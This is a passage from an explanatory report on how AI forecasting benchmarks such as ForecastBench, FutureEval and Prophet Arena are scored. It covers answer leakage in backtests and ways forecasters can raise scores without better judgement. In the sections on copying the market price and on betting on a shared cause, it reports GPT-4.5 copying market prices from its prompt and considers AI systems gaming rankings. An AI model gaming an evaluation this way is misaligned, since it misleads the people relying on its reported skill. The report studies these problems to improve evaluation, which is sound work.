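An index of 75.6 doesn't mean the superforecasters were right 75.6% of the time. *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* (Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds) gives the example of someone who says 51% for every event that happens and 49% for every event that doesn't. That person favors the correct outcome every time but has an index of only 51.

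They first claimed that the index was strictly proper, then corrected this in March 2026 after two readers spotted the mistake. With a single question, taking the square root cancels the squaring, so forecasters can improve their expected score by exaggerating, as in the right-hand column of the earlier table. The problem nearly disappears with ten independent questions, and ForecastBench uses hundreds of questions. The conversion also leaves the rankings unchanged, because ForecastBench averages the scores before taking the square root.

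### How the superforecasters' index fell

Between April and August 2026, the superforecasters' index on market questions fell by 4.7 points, although they made no new forecasts. The anchor rose by 37% because newly resolved questions made the pool harder for the market to predict. The April anchor below is calculated from the market's published index on that date.

| | April 9 | August 10 |
|---|---|---|
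| Superforecasters' adjusted score | −0.0173 | −0.0173 |
| Anchor | 0.0561 | 0.0769 |
| Rescaled score | 0.0388 | 0.0596 |
| Superforecasters' index | 80.3 | 75.6 |
| Index of the market price itself | 76.3 | 72.3 |
| Superforecasters' lead over the market | 4.0 | 3.3 |

One more of the superforecasters' questions resolved in July, but Dominus reports that this barely changed their adjusted score. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, had published the figure of 80.3 in April, when it was correct.

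The anchor is the same for everyone, so it can't change the ranking on a given day, but comparisons between days can be misleading. In August, a system from the company Cassi AI had an index of 76.6, which seems almost four points behind the superforecasters' April figure. With the April anchor, it would have scored about 81.5, one point ahead of them. Dominus recommends quoting the adjusted score, which doesn't have this problem.

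The choice of scale also affects projections. When the institute adopted the index in early 2026, its projected date for AI to match the superforecasters moved from March to May 2027, even though the forecasts were the same. The date moved because a straight trend in Brier scores becomes a curve on the index. Both dates were too late, since the institute reported likely parity in July 2026.

### FutureEval, Prophet Arena and FutureX

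Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026) tests models and complete forecasting systems separately, while ForecastBench's main leaderboard combines them. To compare models, Metaculus gives each one the same fixed prompt on most of its open questions. To compare systems, it runs tournaments in which developers enter their own bots, with $175,000 in prizes a year. Metaculus estimates that a good harness improves forecasts as much as about nine months of progress in the underlying model, so a leaderboard that mixes harnesses can be a poor measure of the models alone.

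The main tournament lasts about four months, with 300 to 500 questions planned for the summer 2026 round. *Announcing Metaculus Summer 2026 FutureEval Bot Tournament* (2026) lists yes-or-no questions, multiple-choice questions and two kinds with numerical answers.

FutureEval uses *peer scores*, which compare each forecaster with the others on the same question. Against a single opponent, the score is:

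Peer score = 100 × ln(p / q)

Here p is the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, and q is the opponent's. With several opponents, Metaculus averages the results. A bot that forecasts 80% against an opponent's 60% gains 29 points if the event happens and loses 69 if it doesn't. Honest reporting is still the best strategy, because the bot can't affect its opponent's forecast.

Unlike the Brier score, this rule has no limit on the penalty for being nearly certain of the wrong outcome. That may be one reason most winning bots limit how high or low their probabilities can go.

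Metaculus also pays professional forecasters to answer some of the tournament questions, and hides their forecasts so that the bots can't copy them, although the bots may find market prices for similar questions elsewhere. The professionals and bots answer the same questions in the same season, so the comparison doesn't depend on old human forecasts, as ForecastBench's does. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professionals led a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question in summer 2026.

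A disadvantage of peer scores is that they depend on who else takes part, so an unchanged bot will score lower if its rivals improve. In the Forecasting Research Institute's simulations, peer scores had a correlation of 0.81 with the true ranking, higher than the ordinary Brier score but lower than ForecastBench's adjusted Brier score.

Prophet Arena, the University of Chicago test, groups its questions by event. An election with ten candidates may have ten separate yes-or-no markets, and another event may have only one. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) explains that the test averages the Brier scores within each event before averaging across events, so that events with many markets don't dominate the overall score.

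The averaging method can change a score a lot. Suppose a model has a squared error of 0.01 on each of nine markets about one event, and 0.36 on a single market about another. A simple average over the ten markets gives 0.045, but Prophet Arena's method gives 0.185. The simple average would mostly reward the model for recognizing that long shots are unlikely.

FutureX, a live benchmark from 2025, tests AI agents that search the web. It collects questions and answers automatically and adds new questions every day. The questions range from simple choices to open-ended, and grading is mainly based on whether the agent's answer is correct. This approach allows a wider variety of questions than ForecastBench's yes-or-no format, but it reveals less about whether a model's confidence is justified.

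### What waiting for the outcome secures and costs

Live forecasting tests ask about outcomes that don't exist yet, so organizers can rule out memorized answers without inspecting a model's training data or trusting its stated knowledge cutoff. They only need to record each forecast before the outcome is known. ForecastBench doesn't accept forecasts on questions that have already resolved, and it publishes each set of forecasts a day after the deadline so outsiders can check them against later events.

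The first drawback of live tests is delay. A model that just misses a round waits up to two weeks for the next one and then 50 days for a place on the main leaderboard. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra about two months apart, so a model may have a successor by the time its ranking appears. Long-range questions take much longer to resolve. More than a third of the superforecasters' market questions from July 2024 were still open two years later, and the ten-year dataset forecasts from that round won't resolve until 2034. Current scores therefore mostly reflect short-range forecasting.

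The second drawback is noise, because each event happens only once. The 95% confidence interval for the superforecasters' adjusted market score runs from −0.0354 to −0.0016, or roughly 73 to 80 on the August index. Cassi AI's adjusted score was better by only 0.0047. Narrowing the superforecasters' margin of error to 0.0047 would take about 740 resolved questions instead of 57, assuming independent questions.

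In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) avoid both the delay and most of the noise by asking about simulated worlds. They run a city-building game, a strategy game or a disease model up to a certain point and describe the situation to the AI model. They then continue the simulation from that point about 1,000 times, with different random events in each run. If a city has a flood in 300 of 1,000 runs, the true probability is about 30%, and a forecast of 50% scores (0.5 − 0.3)² = 0.04 whatever happens in any single run.

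It is hard to know whether skill in these worlds carries over to the real one. Across 24 models, the simulation scores correlated at 0.86 with the Epoch Capabilities Index, the general measure described earlier. They also correlated with results on FutureEval and Prophet Arena, but after the researchers accounted for general capability, the remaining correlation was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The simulators are also open source, so a lab could train a model on them.

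The third drawback of live tests is that many questions are correlated. A share price that is above its starting value after 30 days is more likely to be above it after 90, and a general rise in the stock market affects dozens of questions. In the ForecastBench data that Murphy used, 200 dataset questions produced 591 outcomes. If each question had three outcomes with a correlation of 0.5 between them, the 600 outcomes would carry only as much information as 300 independent ones.

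The superforecasters' results have the same problem. Their overall score includes 521 dataset results, but their question set had only about 110 dataset questions, so most questions count several times. In one comparison, Murphy allowed for this by treating all the outcomes of a question as a single unit when calculating the margin of error. That still doesn't account for a market crash or a war that affects many questions. Kučinskas and colleagues argue that ForecastBench reduces the problem by covering many subjects and time spans.

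## Why tests on past events leak their answers

Most forecasting research gives up the protection of live questions to get results sooner. Another reason is that a developer who changes a bot's prompt can't rerun a live tournament to compare the old and new versions, as FutureSearch's *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (2026) explains. The company therefore develops its forecaster on BTF-3, a set of 1,907 questions that have already resolved. One run costs about $2,000 and takes hours. Because every version answers the same questions, FutureSearch could measure a small lead of 0.010 in Brier score to within about 0.003.

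In a backtest, the answer already exists and can reach the model through the evidence it reads or its training data. Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, call these "feature leakage" and "parametric leakage". *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* gives examples of both and notes that, less obviously, the question itself can reveal the answer.

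### Questions that give away their answers

Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. Her death in 2022 settled the question, so a backtest in 2025 could include it. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the only answer that could be confirmed by 2025 was "no". A model that knows the test takes place in 2025 can therefore deduce the answer without knowing anything about her health.

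Questions with distant deadlines can give away a "yes" in the same way. A dataset built by Halawi and colleagues contains questions that resolved between June 2023 and January 2024, including whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. That question could have resolved so early only if the war had already begun. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* found that at least 3.8% of the questions in this dataset resolved early and so need no forecasting. In PROPHET, a 2025 dataset unrelated to Prophet Arena, the share was at least 10%.

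Even these small shares matter, because the differences between good forecasters are also small. If a model that would normally have a Brier score of 0.2 on such questions deduced every answer, its average would improve by about 0.008 on the first dataset and 0.02 on the second, which is comparable to the lead that FutureSearch measured. The remedy is to use only questions for which every possible answer could be confirmed by the test date, although this leaves fewer questions.

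Questions written from later news can also leak their answers by being too specific. Daily Oracle, a dataset by Dai and colleagues, uses a language model to turn news articles into questions that someone could supposedly have asked beforehand. One asks whether a body would turn up in a trash can on a particular block of Omira Street in Detroit in early November 2024. Nobody would have thought to ask this unless it had happened. *Pitfalls* estimates that over 90% of the dataset's questions are this specific, though it calls the judgment subjective.

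They checked for such hints by training DeBERTa, a small language model from 2021, on the earlier questions and testing it on the later ones. It had no documents to read and was too old to know the events. It still got over 80% of the yes-or-no questions right, when guessing would give 50%. On questions from Metaculus and Manifold, it got only 55% and 59% right. Dai and colleagues had added altered questions with the opposite answer, but this evidently didn't remove the hints.

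News coverage also has gaps. For example, reporters write less about a company after it closes, so a dataset built from news is unlikely to include a question about its later revenue. A forecaster working before the closure could reasonably have been asked that question.

### Search results from the future

Many backtests let the model search the web but use the search engine's date filter to try to exclude pages published after the forecast date. *TimeSeek* (2026), which tested ten leading models, used such a filter. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested how well these filters work on about 390 resolved Metaculus questions. The researchers collected roughly 100 pages per question and had an AI judge look for information from after the forecast date. With Google's filter, at least one page gave a strong hint for 71% of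 questions and stated the answer for 41%. With DuckDuckGo's, the figures were 81% and 55%.

They found four ways for later information to get past the filter:

- A missile database that first appeared in 2017 listed launches up to 2023, because its owners kept updating it.
- A 2016 article had a list of related stories beside it, one of which reported a North Korean missile launch in December 2023.
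- A page that gave 2020 as its last update mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023.
- A timeline of US–Iran conflict up to 2025 listed no war, which answered a question about whether there would be one by 2024.

To measure the effect on scores, the researchers gave a model different sets of pages for 93 questions. Its Brier score was 0.244 with no pages, 0.242 with clean pages, and 0.108 with pages that contained strong hints or the answer, so the clean pages hardly helped. The researchers had chosen questions with at least one page that stated the answer, so the effect on a typical backtest would be smaller. The effect probably also depends on the age of the questions. About 46% of the pages that Google returned for questions from 2021 contained later information, compared with 27% for 2025.

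Even a page that nobody has changed can leak information through its position in the search results. *Pitfalls* describes a search for "wuhan" limited to pages from before December 2018. The results prominently featured the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became world-famous only after the pandemic began. A model can therefore use today's ranking to infer what later became important. The evidence is a handful of examples, which are only suggestive because there is no record of what the same search would have returned in 2018.

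Some researchers add further checks. Murphy uses several layers of filtering because a page with an early date may have changed since. *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* has a language model inspect every search result and remove those that are too recent or reveal the answer. On 61 past questions, this lowered the scores of five models by 25 to 37 points out of 100. GPT-5.4's score, for example, fell from 64 to 33.

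Part of that fall may come from the filter removing too much. The filter is given the correct answer, and in one case it blocked a legitimate prediction of an award nomination, published two days before the announcement, because the prediction was right. Wang, Wang and Deng (2026) avoid this in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* by using a reviewer model that is given neither the question nor the answer and checks only whether the text was public in time. When they repeated 3,087 reviews with more reasoning effort, they found 14 pages (0.5%) that had wrongly passed. At that rate, an agent that reads 20 pages per question would encounter later information on roughly one question in ten, though not all of it would be relevant.

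### What the model already knows

Removing every leak from the search results doesn't help if the model learned the outcome in training. Researchers usually try to prevent this by choosing events that happened after the model's stated knowledge cutoff, but companies publish that date as a guide for users and don't guarantee that the training data contains nothing later.

*Pitfalls* gives the example of a GPT-4o version from August 2024 with a stated cutoff of October 2023. Asked when President Biden met President Xi in 2023, it replied that it had no information about such a meeting. When the researchers told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, November 15. Newspapers were already discussing a visit in October and the model could have guessed the day, so the answer doesn't prove that its training data included later events.

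*WorldReasoner* (Chi, Chamoun and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence. Without search, GPT-5.4 answered 69.2% of the paper's 120 test questions correctly, but only 52.7% of those that opened after its stated cutoff of August 2025. These figures imply that it answered about 83% of the older questions correctly. The older questions may have been easier, but a gap this large is more likely due to memory.

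A safer limit is the model's release date, since a model with fixed weights can't have learned about anything later. This leaves very few resolved questions for a new model, and most of them will be short-range. Companies have been shortening the time between cutoff and release. If they update their models' knowledge continuously, backtesting may become impossible.

Testers can check for memorized outcomes by asking models the questions without letting them search. Most of the models that Wang and colleagues tested came out after July 1, 2026, the date of the simulated forecasts. Without search, the best of them scored 55 on the Brier Index, only 5 points better than always answering 50%. That low score makes widespread memorization unlikely, but the check could miss a few remembered answers.

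### The same searches before and after the outcome

In *ForecastGym*, Tao, Li and Fan (2026) measured search leaks by running the same searches twice. In September 2026 they recorded what four commercial search services returned for open prediction-market questions. After the questions settled, they repeated two of the original searches for each of 60 questions, with and without a filter for the original date. An AI judge given the outcomes looked for results that all but stated the answer. Gemini 3.8 Flash then made forecasts from the filtered results.

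| Search service | Questions with outcome revealed, no filter | Questions with outcome revealed, date filter | Gemini's Brier score, date filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exa | 90% | 92% | 0.080 |
| Tavily | 87% | 60% | 0.137 |
| Serper | 73% | 43% | 0.194 |

The fourth service, Parallel, has no filter for excluding later pages. Without one, its results revealed the outcome for 90% of the questions.

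Gemini scored 0.224 using the results that Tavily had returned while the questions were open, which is worse than the market's average of 0.176 over all 144 settled questions in the collection. With Exa's filtered results, a model that normally does worse than the market would have appeared to beat it by a wide margin, so an unusually good backtest score is a reason to look for leaks.

Exa's filter achieved nothing because it removed only pages with a late date and let through pages with no date, which made up 61% of its results. Dropping all undated pages would discard most of the original collection, where only 36.8% of documents had a date. Some of the dates were also wrong. Sports sites, for example, may give a preview the date of the upcoming match and later replace the text with the result.

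The experiment may exaggerate the problem for other subjects, because 44 of the 60 questions were about sports and culture, where a single line can answer the question. The judge also flagged 10% of questions in the original live results, mostly because the deciding fact was already public or the judge had made a mistake. The improvement with Serper's results was not statistically significant. These caveats don't come close to explaining the results for Exa.

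It is less clear how much leaks inflated the results of earlier studies. *Pitfalls* acknowledges that it has no proof that published claims about AI forecasters would be weaker without leaks. Leaks may also affect rankings less than absolute scores, if all the models benefit about equally. But a model that searches more thoroughly is more likely to find a leaked answer, so leaks can distort rankings too.

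### Recording the evidence in advance

Tao and colleagues propose recording search results while a question is open and replaying them after it resolves. Results recorded before the outcome contain only what was available then, whatever dates the pages carry. The recording also preserves their original ranking. The first collection contains about 131,000 results for 150 questions, gathered by repeating the searches every two days for two weeks, at a cost of only about $130. During the replay, the model receives each question's results in order, without market prices it could copy.

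The main drawback of replay is that a model can't search for anything new. Another language model chose the searches during recording, so any evidence it didn't look for is missing. Testing a better search strategy requires collecting evidence live again. Replay is therefore a better test of how a model uses evidence than of how it finds it.

Other backtests let agents search more freely but have their own weaknesses. *Bench to the Future* (Wildman, Bosse and colleagues, 2025) stores tens of thousands of web pages for each question for an agent to search. The pages are old enough not to reveal the answer, but the search tool ranks them using a live Google search, so their order may still reflect later events.

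*FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) replays the news day by day from January to March 2026. Agents can search 7.4 million articles up to the simulated date and revise their forecasts as news arrives. The agents have no web access because the researchers had found faults in search services' date filters. However, the researchers generated all 330 questions from Al Jazeera articles published after the events, so the questions may favor things that happened. One model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, lost points by often predicting outcomes such as "no new appointment".

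WorldReasoner also restricts agents to 14,141 stored articles and hides those dated after the simulated forecast. This prevents leaks only if the dates are correct. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast-Dojo*, warn that a single article dated too early could reveal later events. The date a crawler saved a page is safer than the date printed on it, because the saved copy can't contain anything added later.

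Hindsight can affect the choice of questions even when the archive never changes. *Hindcast* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) uses a fixed archive of 18.3 million Reddit posts and comments. It includes only markets for which an automated check that knew the outcome found strong evidence in the archive. A real forecaster can't know in advance which questions will have helpful evidence, so this selection probably makes searching look more useful than it is.

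All these collections lose their value as newer models train on the period they cover. The first *Bench to the Future* appeared in June 2025. *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) reports that by April 2026 most leading models had training data from after its questions were written. The paper's replacement set used questions from October 2025, but Claude Opus 4.7, whose training data runs to January 2026, already seemed to draw on later knowledge when answering them. ForecastGym's rule is to test a model only on questions collected after the model's release. Testing a new model therefore means waiting for new questions and their outcomes, which brings back much of the delay that backtests were meant to avoid.

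Wang and colleagues shorten the wait by building question sets afterwards from a general news archive, so nobody has to plan the collection around particular questions. But some question writers for their first release could already see the outcomes. FutureSearch reports that rankings on its replayed questions match those on live ones, but warns that a team can overfit a benchmark it uses repeatedly. It develops its forecaster on past events and uses live tournaments as the deciding test.

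## Ways to score well on forecasts without better judgement

A live test keeps out leaked answers, but forecasters can still raise their scores without getting better at judging the future. Human forecasting contests had this problem before AI systems entered them. For example, *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) shows that skipping questions can improve a forecaster's score. A forecaster with an average Brier score of 0.16 should expect to worsen it by answering any question whose true probability lies between 20% and 80%, even if she knows that probability exactly. ForecastBench largely prevents this by requiring answers to 95% of its questions and adjusting scores for difficulty, but other tricks are harder to stop.

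### Copying the market price

The easiest strategy on ForecastBench's main leaderboard is to submit the market price supplied with each market question. Dominus used 423,396 resolved market forecasts to calculate how well this would work. The scores below are for August 2026 and use the Brier Index described earlier.

| Forecaster | Brier Index, market questions |
|---|---|
| Someone who always says 50% | 50 |
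| ForecastBench's own models, without the price | 51.5 |
| ForecastBench's own models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Someone who submits the shown price unchanged | 70.93 |
| Someone who submits the newer price from the due date | 72.26 |
| Superforecasters (median forecast) | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI's best entry | 76.6 |

ForecastBench runs its own models twice on the same questions, once with the market price and once without. The price improved the score in 29 of 30 runs, typically by about 16 points. Even with the price, the models scored almost three points worse on average than if they had submitted it unchanged. These models have simple prompts and no access to news, which partly explains why they do so badly without the price.

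Dominus also tested 527 entries against the market. After a correction for multiple tests, 442 did significantly worse than the market and none did significantly better. The test used the market price from the due date, which was more accurate than the price shown to entrants. Some of the 442 may therefore have matched the shown price, although Dominus describes them as losing to it. In a separate count on the public leaderboard, 204 of 273 entries (75%) scored no higher than someone who submitted the shown price, so most teams could have matched or improved their market score by copying it.

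Two forecasters, an entry from Cassi AI (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters' median (p = 0.017), beat the market if each is tested alone, without the correction. Dominus considers this fair because others had singled them out before the analysis. That is a good argument for the superforecasters, who have been ForecastBench's human standard since 2024. It is weaker for Cassi AI, because the Forecasting Research Institute singled out the company's system for its high score, and the August data include the results behind that score.

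The best-known evidence of copying comes from the institute itself. In October 2025, Bastani and colleagues reported that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market prices in its prompt. It gave the exact price on 26 of 122 questions, and its median difference from the price was half a percentage point. Bastani and colleagues called the copying a "shortcut". GPT-4.5 led all other AI models on market questions at the time, although several were newer.

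Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* repeated the 0.994 figure in July 2026 and complained that nobody had examined whether the newer top systems forecast independently. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it benefits from doubts about AI ones, but it didn't produce the figure. The company's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* adds that some superforecasters had expected the benchmark's design to make an early AI win more likely for reasons unrelated to skill.

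Several anonymous entries also stay close to market prices. In one, 67% of forecasts are within half a percentage point of a market price, and in another 58% are. Dominus warns that this doesn't prove copying, because outside teams don't publish what information their systems receive. About half of all market questions also have a price within 5 percentage points of 0% or 100%, where competent forecasters have little room to disagree.

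Forecasters sometimes use the market price openly and sensibly. *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, describes two versions of a system entered by Cassi AI. One compares its finished forecast with the market price and asks a language model to reconsider if they differ a lot. It beat the other version by nearly 0.01 in Brier score. The superforecasters saw prices too, and one wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." Someone who needs an accurate forecast would want the forecaster to use this information, but the resulting score can't show how good the forecaster is without it.

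The Forecasting Research Institute had disclosed most of these problems before Dominus wrote about them. Its original ForecastBench paper reported that the top models all had access to the crowd's forecast, and that the best model without it was less accurate. In its July 2026 announcement, the institute cautioned that its results were more consistent with AI matching superforecasters than with AI beating them. Dominus acknowledges these disclosures and objects mainly to other people repeating the scores without mentioning them.

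One counter-measure is to hide the market price from models, as ForecastBench does on its Baseline leaderboard. This raised the apparent rate of progress on market questions from 0.015 to 0.036 Brier points a year. But models then can't have web access, because they could look up the price, so the test leaves out the search tools that a practical forecasting system would use.

The other is to show everyone the price and measure how much they improve on it, which *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* recommends. ForecastBench's adjusted score already does this, and Dominus wants the leaderboard to mark the score that pure copying would earn. But improvements on a good market are small, so detecting them takes many questions. A system might also beat one market by copying a better one. In a Financial Times test that Good Judgment describes, an AI system's explanation for one interest-rate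 forecast was that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers".

Forecasters can also copy each other to score well on platforms that compare them. If two people forecast 20% and 80% and the event happens, their Brier scores are 0.64 and 0.04, an average of 0.34. Someone who submits the average of their forecasts, 50%, scores 0.25. Both the average score and the copier's score are the same if the event doesn't happen, so the copier beats the average without knowing anything about the question. Sempere and Lawsen prove that this works whenever the other forecasters disagree. Platforms can prevent it by hiding forecasts until the deadline, but then forecasters can't learn from each other.

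### Betting on a shared cause

Many questions can depend on the same event. Suppose a test asks 100 questions about government policy shortly before an election. Each policy has an 80% chance of happening if one party wins and a 20% chance if the other does, and the parties are equally likely to win. The honest forecast for every question is 50%. A gambler acts as if the first party is certain to win and says 80% throughout. Their expected Brier scores are:

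| Forecast on every question | First party wins | Second party wins | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (honest) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 80% (gambler) | 0.16 | 0.52 | 0.34 |
| 20% (opposite gambler) | 0.52 | 0.16 | 0.34 |

The gambler scores worse on average but beats the honest forecaster about half the time. Adding questions about the same election doesn't help, because one result still decides most of them. If the 100 events were unrelated and each had a 50% chance, the gambler would beat the honest forecaster only if at least 66 of them happened, and the chance of that is about one in 1,000.

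*Pitfalls* gives the example of someone in September 2024 forecasting whether the US government would resume collecting student loan payments in 2025. It also works through a version with biased coins and a logarithmic score. Under a strictly proper scoring rule such as this one, honest forecasts give the best expected score, but they don't always give the best chance of coming first.

Some human contestants have deliberately exploited this difference. *Pitfalls* quotes the winner of a 2022 forecasting contest as saying he structured his answers "to maximize my probability of winning". *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) describes another case, from a 2017 contest to predict college basketball games. The winner, Andrew Landgraf, modeled both the games and his competitors' likely entries. He then searched for the entry most likely to finish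 in the top five, the places that won prizes.

Sempere and Lawsen simulated a contest between a perfect forecaster and 30 others on five unrelated questions with numerical answers. With honest forecasts, the perfect forecaster finished in the top three 13.5% of the time. Distorting one forecast raised this to 16.2%, and distorting two raised it to 17.3%. The researchers picked the best of many distortions, so luck may account for a little of the gain. The incentive to distort a single forecast was much weaker in contests with more than about ten questions, so it shouldn't matter much in a test with hundreds of unrelated questions, but real questions are often related.

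It is unclear whether AI systems bet this way. *Pitfalls* notes that current models may not be consistent enough to assume the same election result in every answer. But the bet can distort a ranking even if nobody intends it. If many models take part and each leans towards a different view of the future, the one whose view happens to come true will rank first and look better than it is.

The natural remedy is to test forecasters over several separate periods. In the election example, the gambler's chance of beating the honest forecaster falls to one in four over two unrelated elections and one in eight over three. But dozens of ForecastBench rounds can depend on the same election, so the organizers may have to wait years for a second one.

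Contest organizers can also change how they award prizes. Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest that picks its winner by a fixed rule, without chance, can always make honesty the single best strategy. They propose a lottery in which better forecasters have better odds. With n forecasters and scores between 0 and 1, where higher is better, the chance of winning is:

Chance = 1/n + (1/n) × (own score − average score of the others)

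With ten forecasters, one who scores 0.1 better than the rest has an 11% chance of winning, compared with 10% for an average forecaster. Forecasters do best by reporting what they believe, but luck largely decides who wins. A second version runs a separate lottery for each question and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. With enough questions, this version almost always picks the best forecaster. But it guarantees honesty only if learning the outcome of one question wouldn't change anyone's forecast for another, which isn't true in the election example.

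Organizers could instead pay every forecaster according to their score. This rewards honesty, but Witkowski and colleagues point out that many small payments attract less attention than one large prize and cost more to administer. Paying by score also doesn't remove the publicity a company gets from topping a leaderboard.

### Several entries from one team

A team could enter both gamblers from the election example. One of them would almost certainly beat the honest forecaster whichever party won, and the team could advertise that one. Even without this planning, a team with several entries can benefit from luck.

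The best-of-N arithmetic described earlier for Arena gives a rough idea of how much a team could gain by submitting several entries. Dominus' confidence interval for Cassi AI's adjusted score implies a standard error of about 0.009. With that much noise, the best of ten equally good entries would score about 0.014 better than their average by chance, if their luck were independent. That is three times Cassi AI's lead over the superforecasters. The real gain would be smaller, because one team's entries answer the same questions and often make similar forecasts.

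Multiple entries from one team are common on ForecastBench. Cassi AI entered two versions, and the Forecasting Research Institute reported in July 2026 that three entries from a company called Torchcast led the preliminary leaderboard. Submitting several entries isn't evidence of gaming. Outsiders learned from comparing Cassi AI's two entries that adjusting towards the market price helps.

Anonymous entries make selection harder to see, because a team could enter anonymously and reveal its name only after a good result. The public would then hear about its successes but not its failures. In July, an anonymous entry ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, but the leaderboard shows such entries only to readers who turn on an option for anonymous teams. Unlike private test results on Arena, a team's failures would remain in the public data, because ForecastBench publishes every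 set of forecasts.

Other contests limit entries. Metaculus voids all of a person's entries if they enter one of its competitions more than once, and its rules forbid using extra email addresses, identities or devices to do so. Its *Spring 2026 AI Forecasting Benchmark Series* allowed one prize-eligible bot per user and required developers to be willing to share their code or describe how the bot works. *Submitting Forecasts*, a rules page from the European weather forecasting center ECMWF, lets each team in the center's AI contest use up to three models.

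Such limits make it harder for teams to compare versions in public, and they work only if the organizers know who is behind each account. A better check is to choose the best entry on one set of questions and report its score on a later set, because luck on the first set doesn't carry over to the second. This requires another wait, which would be about 50 days under ForecastBench's current schedule.

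A team can also use extra accounts to make its main entry look good by comparison. Sempere and Lawsen note that this works when forecasters choose their own questions and few rivals have picked the same ones. It gives no advantage when all the bots answer the same questions, because the rivals' scores rise too. For example, if two bots both give 80% to an event that happens, each has a peer score of 0. If the first bot's developer adds a third bot that says 20%, both of the original bots' scores rise to 69. ForecastBench's market score prevents the trick because it compares each entry with the market, not with other entrants.

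### Questions that resolve early

Like the backtest question about civil war in Sudan, many live questions can resolve early only as "yes". A leaderboard that counts only resolved questions will therefore include the early "yes" outcomes first.

Suppose 100 questions each ask about a different event in the next five years. Each event has a 30% chance of happening by the deadline and a 10% chance of happening in the first year. After a year, about ten questions have resolved, all as "yes". On those ten, an honest forecaster who said 30% has a Brier score of 0.49, while one who said 90% scores 0.01 (lower is better). Once all 100 have resolved, the honest forecaster can expect 0.21 and the other 0.57, but a newer model will probably have replaced both by then.

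Comparing forecasts with the market price doesn't remove this advantage, because anyone who forecasts above the price gains on every early "yes". It is unclear how much this affects ForecastBench, since many of its market questions have near deadlines. But human forecasters have noticed the incentive. Sempere and Lawsen quote a forecaster in the top 1% on the platform CSET-Foretell, who expected many points from an early "yes" on a question about antitrust lawsuits. He noted that a "no" would probably come years later, when "I wouldn't care about my Foretell predictions".

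The scoring rule on Good Judgment Open and similar platforms made this worse in 2021. A forecast from the first two weeks counted fully if the question resolved then, but only slightly if the question ran for a year. Someone who thought an event had a 10% chance of happening in the first two weeks, and no chance after that, could get the best expected score by reporting 74%. ForecastBench avoids this flaw because it takes only one forecast per market question.

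Organizers can avoid the bias by counting a question only after its deadline, even if it resolves sooner, but that delays the results. Karger and colleagues originally scored forecasts on open questions against the platform's latest crowd forecast. This let those questions count immediately, but it rewarded anyone who copied the crowd.

### Wrong resolutions and manipulation

The official outcome of a question is sometimes wrong. *Pitfalls* reports that Polymarket has repeatedly resolved questions in mistaken or controversial ways. The paper also cites a study that used an AI search tool to resolve questions automatically, with an error rate of 1% to 5%.

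These errors are large compared with the differences between top forecasters. A forecaster who says 2% gets a Brier score of 0.0004 if the question correctly resolves as "no", but 0.96 if it wrongly resolves as "yes". One such error in 100 questions adds almost 0.01 to the average, about twice the gap between Cassi AI and the superforecasters. The errors hurt everyone who was confident and right, so they mostly add noise to the ranking, but they also reward forecasters who predict how the platform will rule instead of what will happen.

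Wrongly resolved questions also reward caution. *Pitfalls* analyzes a simple case with a logarithmic score, where true probabilities are spread evenly between 0% and 100%. If 5% of resolutions are wrong, a forecaster does best by never going below about 9% or above about 91%. Staying within that range improves the score without better knowledge of events, but it makes the forecasts less useful when the forecaster is almost certain.

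Organizers can have people check disputed outcomes or use only questions they can settle with official data. Human review takes time and still involves judgment, while using only official data excludes many of the one-off political and business events that people want forecasts about.

A forecaster or trader might also try to mislead others. In July 2017, an organization called Delphi Analytica published a dubious poll that put the musician Kid Rock ahead of Michigan senator Debbie Stabenow. On the prediction market PredictIt, the price of a contract on her re-election fell from 78 cents to as low as 63, then ended the day at 70. Sempere and Lawsen retell this case from news reports. A political scientist quoted there thought the main motive was probably to fool the press, and moving the market was secondary. The organization denied trying to move the market. A second fake pollster, CSP Polling,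 released polls on several elections that year.

The same trick could affect an AI forecasting test. A system that searches the web could believe the fake poll, and a system that copies the market would copy the distorted price. The distorted price could also make other forecasters look better than they are. Suppose ForecastBench had used 63 cents as its reference price and the senator had won. A forecaster who kept to the earlier price of 78 cents would have beaten the market by almost 0.09, four times Cassi AI's average lead over the market.

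These are possibilities, and neither of the 2017 cases involved an AI benchmark. In 2021, Sempere and Lawsen didn't consider misleading information an urgent problem for forecasting contests, but thought this might be only because the contests were small. ForecastBench chooses heavily traded questions, which gives it some protection because moving those markets takes more money. Organizers could also average the price over several days, but the average would react more slowly to real news. Limiting AI systems to trusted websites would keep out many fake pages, but also useful evidence from less familiar sources.

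Finally, a forecaster may be able to influence the event itself. The forecasting platform Manifold encourages people to bet on their own goals, and *Pitfalls* found questions there such as "Will I lift weights today?", which the person asking can settle. Excluding questions with few traders removes many of these, but *Pitfalls* found that it also removes many reasonable questions, especially short-range ones. Public events are harder to control, but a widely used forecast could still change what people do. Xu and colleagues list this feedback between forecasts and outcomes as an open problem.

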